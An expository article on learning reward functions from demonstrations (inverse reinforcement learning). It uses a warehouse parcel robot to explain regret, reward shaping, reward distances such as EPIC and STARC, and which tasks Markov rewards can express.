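# Task-aligned and demonstration-fitting reward functions in learning from demonstrations

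## Learning a reward function from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a skill from recordings of an expert. For example, an algorithm can use recordings of a person steering a robot arm or driving a car to produce a controller for the same task. Some of these algorithms first infer a reward function, a rule that scores each action the machine could take, and choose it so that the recorded behaviour scores well. They then train the machine to score as highly as possible under that rule. Researchers call the first step inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL risks producing a reward function that gives the recordings an excellent score but still scores some failed attempts at the task above some successful ones.

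### Policies, rewards and regret

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters. For a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse, the state would include its position and whether it still holds the parcel. The actions would be moving to a neighbouring floor tile and releasing the parcel, and the transition probabilities would account for the chance that a wheel slips.

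A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Two runs of the same policy can produce different trajectories if the policy randomises or, for example, the robot is on a slippery floor. A demonstration is a trajectory from an expert. The expert is often a human operator, but Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, also allow for an existing control program, a store of historical data or a mixture of several experts. Demonstrations contain states and actions but no rewards.

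A reward function r assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Adding up these numbers over a run, and averaging over the runs that a policy could produce, gives the policy utility:

$$U_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here τ is a trajectory, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after eight steps adds 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 4.3. With γ = 1 and runs of limited length, the utility is the expected total reward. The reward function scores only single steps, so we compare policies by their utilities, which score each policy as a whole.

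Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, r) = \max_{\pi'} U_r(\pi') - U_r(\pi)$$

Regret is never negative, and it is zero for an optimal policy. It is defined relative to a reward function, so a policy can have zero regret under one reward function and large regret under another. Most IRL methods try to minimize some form of the expert's regret, which is the regret of the demonstrations.

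In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies r, and the algorithm searches by trial and error for a policy with high utility. IRL instead infers r from observed behaviour.

### Why not simply copy the actions?

Writing a reward function by hand is hard. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function would need an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could specify the weights with any confidence, though both could drive competently. They add in a footnote that the true reward may be easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but an algorithm needs it as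 a function of the states. They also report, from their own experience with robots and from conversations with engineers, that people often tweak a reward by hand until it produces the behaviour they want.

Gammelli and colleagues add that an optimiser can exploit a badly written reward in unwanted ways, and that learning by trial and error on real hardware can be expensive or dangerous. Demonstrating the task avoids much of this. However, they suggest reinforcement learning where a good simulator makes trial runs easy, and they warn that a learner may perform poorly if the expert is inconsistent or mediocre.

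The most direct way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which learns a policy without a reward function. The algorithm treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action in that state as the correct output, then fits a policy to these pairs by supervised learning.

The classic objection to behavior cloning is that small errors compound. A cloned policy makes a mistake and reaches a state the expert never visited. It has no example to follow there, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further away. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes this problem and introduces DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert supplies the right action for the states the learner actually reaches. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) sets out the standard bound. If a run lasts H steps,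 each step is worth at most 1, and the cloned policy chooses wrongly on a fraction ε of the expert's states, the loss of utility can reach roughly εH², because a mistake can happen at any of the H steps and spoil all the steps after it. For ε = 0.001, the loss can reach about 10 points out of a possible 100 when H = 100, and about 40 out of 200 when H = 200.

Foster and colleagues later weakened the objection considerably. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's actions. They proved that, for a given number of recordings, the utility loss grows only in proportion to H if the expert never randomises and uses the same rule at every step. If the total reward of a run also stays within a fixed range, the utility loss does not grow with H at all. The proof assumes that the class of policies considered contains the expert's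 own. For experts that randomise, quadratic growth remains unavoidable in the worst case. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not widen as runs became longer.

Cloning can still fail in practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines that act in the world, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs by itself. It attributes such failures to limited data coverage, training choices and changed conditions at deployment, not to supervised learning itself. Compounding error is a real problem, but on its own it is a fairly weak reason to learn a reward function first.

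The better reason is that a reward function defines the task. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy for the warehouse robot might be "turn left at the third shelf". If the shelf is moved, that instruction no longer works, but the robot can still use "10 points for a delivered parcel" to work out a new route. Blindly repeating an expert's trajectory similarly fails on the highway because the traffic is different every time.

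Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it both for teaching a machine a skill and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relates IRL to economists' methods for inferring preferences from choices, quotes their remark that a reward often gives a "much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy does.

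IRL can be used for imitation in two stages. First, the algorithm looks for a reward function r\* under which the expert does well compared with the alternatives, usually assuming that the expert is optimal or close to it. Then it runs reinforcement learning with r\* as the reward and keeps the resulting policy. Many algorithms alternate between the stages, using each new policy to find faults in the current reward. Because r\* also scores states that appear in no demonstration, the learner can practise in them, which is how the method gets around compounding errors. However, the scores in those states may be wrong, since there are no demonstrations to check them against.

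### The task, or only the demonstrations?

The second stage depends entirely on the inferred reward r\*, so it matters whether r\* captures the task or only the demonstrations.

Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward function, and their guarantee does not require it to. They proved that the learner will perform nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, provided that this reward is a weighted sum of features the designer has listed in advance, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. The learner can discard the inferred reward once the policy is good enough. In one version, the algorithm returns a set of policies, and a person examines them and picks one that performs acceptably, using knowledge of the task that comes from outside the demonstrations.

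A reward function that serves only as scaffolding is enough to match the expert in the expert's own surroundings. Transfer to new surroundings is the best reason for inferring a reward function, but it also requires the most accurate one. If an engineer carries a reward function over to a new warehouse, it has to be right about what counts as success there, because there is no expert behaviour left to match.

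In robotics, *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) similarly distinguishes IRL, which explains demonstrated behaviour through rewards, from models that score progress or completion directly from observations such as camera images. A policy can get a high score from a progress or completion model without behaving like the demonstrator.

In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) called an inferred reward's agreement with the demonstrations "data alignment" and its agreement with the objective behind them "task alignment". They argued that IRL-based imitation had concentrated on data alignment at the expense of task alignment. The distinction grew out of their earlier preprint, *PAGAR* (2023), which considered a reward task-aligned if the performance of policies under that reward accurately indicates which of them succeed at the task and which fail.

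### A parcel robot with four policies

A small example makes the difference concrete. A robot has to deliver a parcel in a warehouse where a marked path runs across part of the floor. The operator wants the parcel to arrive and does not mind which way it travels. The robot has four policies to choose from:

- Expert follows the marked path for 8 steps and delivers the parcel.
- Shortcut crosses the open floor without touching the path and delivers the parcel.
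- Patrol travels along the path for 10 steps and delivers nothing.
- Idle stays where it is.

Expert and Shortcut are acceptable, meaning that they accomplish the task. They rank equally, above Patrol and Idle. This ranking comes from what the operator wants, not from any reward function.

All the demonstrations come from Expert, so every recording shows one delivery and eight steps on the path. The data don't show which of these is the purpose and which is a habit. An algorithm inferring a reward could therefore credit the delivery, the path steps or a mixture of both. The table gives four such candidate rewards and the utility of each policy under them. There is no discounting (γ = 1) and no randomness, so each utility is the total reward of one run.

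| | Expert | Shortcut | Patrol | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps on the marked path | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Utility under r1** (10 per delivery) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Utility under r2** (1 per path step) | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Utility under r3** (5 per delivery plus 1 per path step) | 13 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| **Utility under r4** (10 per delivery plus 0.1 per path step) | 10.8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

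Each of the four rewards is a weighted sum of two features, the form that Abbeel and Ng assumed for driving. They showed that a policy's expected feature totals determine its utility under any such reward, so the two counts at the top of each column are enough to calculate a policy's entries. For example, Expert's entry under r4 is 10 × 1 for the delivery plus 0.1 × 8 for the path steps, or 10.8.

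A policy's regret is the highest utility in the row minus the policy's own utility. Under r2, Patrol has the highest utility, 10, and Expert has 8, so the expert's regret is 10 − 8 = 2.

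## How a reward function ranks policies

The four rewards in the table rank the same four policies in different orders. Both r3 and r4 rank Expert first, but r3 ranks Patrol second and r4 ranks Shortcut second. Drawing the policies as points makes it easier to see where these orders come from and which changes to a reward preserve them.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

A policy's utility depends on what the policy does and on how much the reward function pays for it. The occupancy measure separates the two. For each state and action, it records how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less:

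$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

With γ = 0.9, if the policy always visits a pair at steps 0 and 2 and at no other step, that pair's entry is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81.

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so we can add up a policy's rewards pair by pair instead of step by step:

$$U_r(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\eta^\pi\cdot r$$

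The last expression is an inner product, the sum of each occupancy entry times the matching reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that this splits the calculation into a step that doesn't involve the reward and a step that is linear in it. Each policy is a point in a space with one axis per state-action pair. The reward function is an arrow in that space, and a policy's utility is how far its point lies in the arrow's direction, multiplied by the arrow's length.

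A real warehouse would need hundreds of axes, but two are enough for the parcel rewards: deliveries and path steps. Each is a sum of occupancy entries.

```
path steps
  10 | Patrol
   8 |                     Expert
     |
     |
   0 | Idle                Shortcut
     +------------------------------
       0                   1    deliveries
```

The arrow for r2 points straight up, because r2 pays only for path steps, and the arrow for r1 points to the right. Two policies tie when the arrow is perpendicular to the line between them. Expert makes one more delivery than Patrol and two fewer path steps, so they tie when a delivery is worth exactly two path steps. Shortcut and Patrol tie when it is worth ten. Turning the arrow from vertical to horizontal gives these orders:

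| Value of one delivery, in path steps | Order of the policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patrol > Expert > Shortcut = Idle | r2 |
| Between 0 and 2 | Patrol > Expert > Shortcut > Idle | |
| Between 2 and 10 | Expert > Patrol > Shortcut > Idle | r3 |
| More than 10 | Expert > Shortcut > Patrol > Idle | r4 |
| Path steps are worth nothing | Expert = Shortcut > Patrol = Idle | r1 |

If the arrow turns further, so that path steps cost something, Shortcut overtakes Expert.

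### Same optimum, same order, same utilities

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies, rank all policies in the same order, or give every policy the same utility. Equal utilities imply the same order, and the same order implies the same optimal policies, but neither converse holds.

r3 and r4 share only their optimum. The disagreement about second place is harmless as long as the robot can follow Expert. Suppose a fallen pallet cuts the marked path just before the delivery point, but the robot can still pace up and down the rest of it. A robot trained on r4 will now take the shortcut and deliver, while one trained on r3 will patrol. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, make the same point with three destinations. The user ranks them A > B > C, but the learned reward ranks them A > C > B. The agent goes to A, as it should,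 until A becomes unreachable, and then it heads for the user's least favourite.

Ordering all policies identically is a stricter condition than the table suggests, because "all policies" includes policies that randomise. A new reward, r5, that pays 10 per delivery and 0.5 per path step puts the four policies in the same order as r4. But the two rewards differ on whether Shortcut ranks above a robot that follows Expert on 80% of its runs and idles on the rest. The robot's utility is 0.8 × 10.8 = 8.64 under r4 and 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 under r5, while Shortcut's is 10 under both. Once randomised policies fill in the space between the four points, any change in the arrow's direction changes the order of some pair of policies. Two rewards therefore order all policies identically only if the utility under one is a positive multiple of the utility under the other, plus a constant.

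### Changes that leave the order intact

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which changes to a reward have this effect. Their theorem covers Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and no unreachable states. It also lets the reward depend on the next state s′. Two rewards order all policies identically if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other:

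| Change | New reward | Effect on utility |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | c · r(s, a, s′), with c > 0 | Multiplies every policy's utility by c |
| Potential shaping | r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Lowers every policy's utility by the expected value of Φ(s₀) |
| Redistribution over next states | Any r′ with the same average as r over the next states, for each s and a | None |

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. Each step pays out the discounted potential of the state the robot enters and charges the potential of the state it leaves. Over a run, nearly everything cancels:

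$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect the starting state, so this term changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

For example, suppose the robot starts at a dock, has to pass a halfway mark, and earns 10 for delivering the parcel from there. After that it earns nothing more. Let γ = 0.9, and set Φ to 2 at the dock, 5 at the halfway mark and 0 after delivery. The shaped rewards are:

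- dock to halfway mark: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5
- halfway mark to delivery: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5
- halfway mark back to dock: 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2
- staying at the dock: 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2

The next table compares three policies: Deliver goes straight to the delivery point, Shuttle goes back and forth between the dock and the halfway mark forever, and Idle stays at the dock. The last column shows what happens if the designer adds a bonus of 2.5 for reaching the halfway mark from the dock but no penalty for leaving that mark.

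| | Original utility | With shaping | With a plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 9 | 7 | 11.5 |
| Shuttle | 0 | −2 | 13.2 |
| Idle | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Shaping lowers every policy's utility by 2, the potential of the dock. The plain bonus makes shuttling the best policy because the robot can collect the bonus repeatedly.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential, but only if runs never end. If γ = 1 and a run stops when the parcel arrives, an extra point per step rewards the robot for delaying delivery.

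Redistribution matters when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Suppose moving forward on a slippery floor gets the robot to the next tile with probability 0.8 and makes it skid with probability 0.2. A reward of 5 for arriving and 0 for skidding averages 4, and so does a reward of 0 for arriving and 20 for skidding. Every policy has the same utility under both rewards, but only while the floor stays slippery. Once it dries, the first reward gives 5 for each successful step and the second gives 0. Skalse and Abate give a starker example, with two rewards under which going right is better on a slippery grid. When the grid stops being slippery, going left is better under one of them.

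Scaling and shaping, by contrast, preserve the order of policies whatever the transition probabilities are, although shaping requires the discount factor used in training to match the γ in the shaping formula.

### Changes that preserve only the optimum

Many more changes preserve the optimal policies and nothing else. Skalse and Abate characterise these too. In their definition, an optimal policy takes a best action in every state, including states it never visits. Two rewards r and r′ share their optimal policies if and only if some function ψ, which gives each state a number, satisfies

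$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r'(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi(s')\big]\le\psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under r. Here ψ(s) is the highest utility available from state s under the new reward. The optimal actions have to reach it exactly. Every other action must fall short, but it can fall short by any amount.

That leaves the designer a lot of freedom. In the dock example, the designer could give the robot a reward of 1 for returning from the halfway mark to the dock. Deliver remains the best policy, with a utility of 9, but Shuttle rises from 0 to about 4.7, now well ahead of Idle. Any reward below 1.9 for returning would leave Deliver on top.

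Skalse and Abate also prove that pairs of rewards with the same optimal policies but different policy orders exist in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. They expect the orders in some pairs to differ wildly, but they don't calculate by how much. This is one reason many rewards can fit the same data even when the data are unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem for demonstrations and other data sources.

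### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

It would be useful to have a distance that measures how much a learned reward r̂ disagrees with the true reward r. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why it is misleading to subtract the rewards' values and take the root of the summed squares. Changing a reward from 10 per delivery to 1,000 produces a large distance but leaves the order of all policies unchanged. The distance between 0.01 and −0.01 per delivery is tiny, even though the change reverses that order.

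The plain difference between two reward functions limits the absolute loss in utility. If their values never differ by more than ε, a policy's utility under one is within ε/(1 − γ) of its utility under the other, and choosing a policy by the wrong reward loses at most twice that amount. However, the scale of a reward is arbitrary, so the share of the available utility that the robot loses is a more useful measure. The plain difference does not limit this share. If the true reward is 0.01 per delivery and the robot trains on −0.01, the two values differ by only 0.02, but the robot never delivers and loses all the available utility.

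Better distances first remove the differences that have no effect on the order. They convert each reward to a standard form (canonicalise), remove its scale (normalise), and only then measure how far apart the results are. Gleave and colleagues built the first of these, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its standard form is

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma\,r(S,A,S')\big]$$

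where S, A and S′ are random states and actions from distributions that the user chooses. Any shaping term in r(s, a, s′) cancels against the averages, so a reward and all its shaped versions have the same standard form. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. Correlation ignores scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exact opposites.

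Gleave and colleagues proved that a robot that is optimal under r̂ has a regret under r of at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(r,\hat r)$$

The factor ‖r‖₂ measures the size of the reward's values. K reflects how well the chosen transitions cover those that the two optimal policies make. With 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can reach 40,000. With γ = 0.9, the number in front of ‖r‖₂ would then be 6.4 million. The theorem guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but the bound is very weak at a distance of, say, 0.1. A narrower choice of transitions makes K smaller, provided it still covers the transitions that the optimal policies make.

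EPIC doesn't use transition probabilities, so it can compare rewards for environments that nobody has built yet. But it also compares them on transitions that never happen. Wulfe and colleagues objected in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions, since they lie outside its training data. They proposed a distance, DARD, that accounts for transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues themselves noted that no reward distance can give a lower limit on regret that holds in every environment. If actions have no effect on what happens next, all policies tie and regret is zero, however different the rewards are.

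### What STARC guarantees

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions for a given environment. These distances use the transition probabilities, so they can remove redistribution as well as shaping. One way to put a reward r in standard form is to pick any fixed policy, let V(s) be its expected utility from state s onwards under r, and average r(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the next states s′.

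In the dock example, with Deliver as the fixed policy, V is 9 at the dock and 10 at the halfway mark under the original reward. The standard form is 0 for the two steps that Deliver takes. It is 0 − 9 + 8.1 = −0.9 for staying at the dock and 0 − 10 + 8.1 = −1.9 for going back. Under the shaped reward, V is 7 at the dock and 5 at the halfway mark, but the standard form is the same: −0.2 − 7 + 6.3 = −0.9 for staying and −3.2 − 5 + 6.3 = −1.9 for going back. Dividing the standard form by its length removes the scale. Half the straight-line distance between two rewards' rescaled standard forms is a STARC distance, which lies between 0 and 1.

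Skalse and colleagues proved an upper and a lower bound on regret. Suppose training on r̂ replaces a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that scores at least as high under r̂. The upper bound is

$$U_r(\pi_1)-U_r(\pi_2)\;\le\;B\,\big(\max_\pi U_r(\pi)-\min_\pi U_r(\pi)\big)\,d(r,\hat r)$$

so the loss, as a share of the whole range of utilities, is at most B times the distance. The lower bound has the same form with a smaller constant b: for any two rewards, there is some replacement of this kind that loses at least b times the distance. Both constants are positive and depend on the environment and the chosen STARC distance, but not on the rewards. The bounds cover every pair of policies, whereas EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal ones.

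The size of B matters in practice. One version of the dock reward gives 1 for going back. In standard form, this new reward gives −0.9 for staying at the dock and −0.9 for going back, and its distance from the original is 0.17. A hesitant robot that leaves the dock with probability 1/11 at each step and then delivers has a utility of 4.5 under both rewards. Shuttle has a utility of 4.7 under the new reward and 0 under the original. Replacing the hesitant policy with Shuttle is therefore a small improvement under the new reward, but under the original it loses 4.5 out of a possible 9, or half the range. B has to be at least 2.9 here, and a distance of 0.17 is too large to rule out a serious loss.

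The drawing of points and arrows helps explain why both bounds hold. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC distance matches, up to constant factors, the angle between the two reward arrows after projection onto this solid. The wider the angle, the more pairs of policies the two rewards can order differently. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies identically. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds must also match STARC distances up to constant factors.

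EPIC has neither guarantee in this sense. Its bound scales with the size of the reward's values, which can be very large even when all policies have nearly the same utility. For example, rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 for two equally likely next states average to zero. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation with regret of 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. These tests measured regret only for optimal policies, so they don't test the broader guarantee.

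For the parcel robot, a STARC distance of zero is a stricter condition than the operator needs. r1 and r4 both rank the two delivering policies above Patrol and Idle, but their STARC distance is above zero because r4 ranks Expert above Shortcut and r1 ties them. Calculating the distance also requires a true reward function to compare with, and the operator has supplied only a ranking.

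## Describing a task without a reward function

To judge whether a reward function matches a task, we need a description of the task that does not mention rewards. If we define the operator's task as "maximise r1", then r1 matches the task by definition, and we can no longer ask whether any reward function captures what the operator wants.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. They separate the task from how Alice conveys it to Bob, and treat reward only as a means of conveying it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare this to the distinction between a sentence's form and its meaning. A reward of 7 or a utility of 4.3 has meaning only through the preferences between policies that it produces.

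### Three kinds of task

The simplest description of a task is a single best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a reward function for such a task is rather trivial to construct. For any deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Like all the rewards so far, this is a Markov reward, meaning that it depends only on the current step.

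Specifying only the best policy also leaves the other policies unranked. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a goal and a fire, where "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't distinguish a robot that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the other policies matters in practice.

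Abel and colleagues therefore consider three richer descriptions:

- A set of acceptable policies. All other policies are unacceptable.
- A partial order on policies. Alice might call some policies great, some good and some bad, and leave other pairs uncompared.
- A partial order on trajectories of a fixed length. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

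A reward function can express a set of acceptable policies in two senses, which Abel and colleagues call the equal and range versions. In the equal version, which is stricter, the acceptable policies are all optimal and every other policy is worse. In the range version, the acceptable policies may differ in utility, but each has higher utility than every unacceptable policy. For the parcel robot, r1 meets the equal version because Expert and Shortcut, the acceptable policies, both score 10 and the others score 0. r4 meets only the range version because the acceptable policies have different scores, 10.8 and 10. r3 meets neither because Shortcut scores 5 while Patrol, which is unacceptable, scores 10.

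Abel and colleagues treat the equal version as standard because it is a special case of an order on policies. The range version is closer to what most operators need, because an operator who accepts two routes has no reason to require them to score exactly the same.

### Zhou and Li's definition

Zhou and Li combine a set of acceptable policies with an order. They define a task as a triple $(\Pi, \preceq_{\text{task}}, \Pi_{\text{acc}})$, where Π is the set of policies under consideration, $\preceq_{\text{task}}$ is a partial order on it, and $\Pi_{\text{acc}}$ is a non-empty set of acceptable policies. The triple has to satisfy one condition:

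$$\pi_2 \preceq_{\text{task}} \pi_1 \quad\text{for every } \pi_1\in\Pi_{\text{acc}} \text{ and every } \pi_2\notin\Pi_{\text{acc}}$$

Every acceptable policy must rank at least as high as every unacceptable one. The parcel robot's task meets this condition. The operator does not have to decide whether Patrol is worse than Idle, and could prefer Expert to Shortcut while accepting both.

Ordinary reward maximisation is a special case. Given a reward function r, suppose we rank policies by their utility under r and let $\Pi_{\text{acc}}$ be the set of optimal policies. The condition then holds, because no policy has a higher utility than an optimal one. (Policies can tie, so strictly speaking this order is a preorder.) With r4, only Expert would be acceptable. But the definition also allows a lower threshold. If the operator keeps the order from r4 and accepts any policy with a utility of at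 least 10, Shortcut is acceptable too.

The definition doesn't guarantee that any reward function separates the acceptable policies from the rest.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose the robot passes two blind corners on every run, A and then B, and keeps left or right at each. The forklift drivers can work around a robot on either side, but not one that switches sides. The operator therefore accepts only the two policies that keep to the same side at both corners. The state records where the robot is, but not which side it chose earlier.

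Write U(L,R) for the utility of keeping left at A and right at B. The robot passes each corner exactly once whatever it does, so without discounting its utility is the reward at A plus the reward at B, plus a constant c for the rest of the run. Therefore

$$U(L,L)+U(R,R)=r(A,L)+r(B,L)+r(A,R)+r(B,R)+2c=U(L,R)+U(R,L)$$

If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. The two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward expresses this task, even in the range version. For example, a reward of 1 for keeping left at each corner gives a return of 2 to the policy that always keeps left and 1 to each policy that switches, but 0 to the policy that always keeps right. Discounting doesn't change this, since it only multiplies each corner's reward by a fixed number. The proof also works if the robot circles past the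 corners forever, as long as its choices don't affect how often it passes each one.

The four policies, drawn as points, form a parallelogram with the acceptable ones diagonally opposite each other, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the exact condition for the range version with finitely many policies. A suitable reward exists if and only if the smallest convex region containing the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies doesn't meet the smallest one containing those of the unacceptable policies. Here the two regions meet in the middle of the parallelogram, at the policy that tosses a coin at each corner.

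Miura also considers several rewards at once, each with a minimum that an acceptable policy must reach. This can express any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. For the corners, the operator could count +1 for left at A and −1 for left at B, and require the average total to be zero. Both acceptable policies pass and both switching policies fail. The coin-tossing robot also passes, although it switches sides on half its runs.

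Abel and colleagues proved that each of their three kinds of task has instances that no Markov reward can express. In their main example, the mirror image of the corner task, the agent has to take different actions in two states. In another, the agent may move across a grid in any direction but must never change direction. A third, less interesting example accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical runs, so no reward can separate them.

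An operator could accept any of 15 non-empty sets of the four corner policies. Markov rewards can express 13 of these sets in the range version, all except the two pairs at opposite corners of the parallelogram, but only 9 in the equal version. For example, suppose the operator accepts everything except keeping right at both corners. A reward of 1 for each corner where the agent keeps left ranks the three acceptable policies above the fourth, but any reward that makes those three tie makes the fourth tie with them too.

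Abel and colleagues ran a larger version of this count. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions, and checked which sets a reward could express. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed. The equal version failed more often than the range version, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. These tests show that inexpressible tasks occur outside contrived examples, but people don't choose tasks at random, so the percentages are of little use for estimating how often a real operator would run into one.

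### Finding a reward or ruling one out

Abel and colleagues also found an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It relies on linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. For the equal version, it works as follows:

1. List the neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
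2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every neighbour.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same utility and every neighbour to fall short of it by at least ε. These constraints are linear because utility is linear in the rewards.
4. Make ε as large as possible, with the rewards kept within a fixed range. If ε is positive, the rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

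For the range version, the constraints instead require every acceptable policy to beat every neighbour.

Checking only the neighbours saves a lot of work. With 10 states and 4 actions there are over a million deterministic policies, but each acceptable policy has at most 30 neighbours. The proof that this is enough uses the standard fact that, in a Markov decision process, a chain of improvements leads from any policy to an optimal one, with each improvement changing the action in one state. A chain that starts at an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set, because it would have to pass through a neighbour, and the constraints make every neighbour worse than every acceptable policy. So the optimal policy is acceptable. A chain that starts at an unacceptable policy must therefore enter the acceptable set, and it has to do so through a neighbour that is at least as good as the starting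 policy. Since every acceptable policy is better than that neighbour, it is also better than the starting policy.

In the corner task, the neighbours are the two policies that switch sides. The equation above forces ε to be zero or less, so the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

Abel and colleagues tested the algorithm on the grid with the fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. They specified two very cautious policies as acceptable, and an agent trained on the reward the algorithm produced quickly learned one of them. An agent trained on the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire came close to, but did not quite match, an accepted policy, because that reward makes different policies optimal. The comparison is unfair to the usual reward, since the algorithm designed its reward from the accepted policies.

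The algorithm is more useful as a theoretical test than as a design tool. It needs the transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies, and an operator who could write that list would have little need to train the robot. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the list can be enormous. If the designer can use only a fixed, finite set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard even for an order on policies, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

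Abel and colleagues extended the algorithm to look for one reward that works in several environments. They also proved that such a reward may not exist, even when the task has a suitable reward in each environment. An engineer may therefore be unable to reuse a reward function in a new warehouse.

### What the reward hypothesis requires

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The corner task looks like a counterexample. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out what the hypothesis requires of a goal, without accepting or rejecting it. They start from preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. One policy is preferable to another if, from some length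 onwards, the histories it produces are always preferable to the other's.

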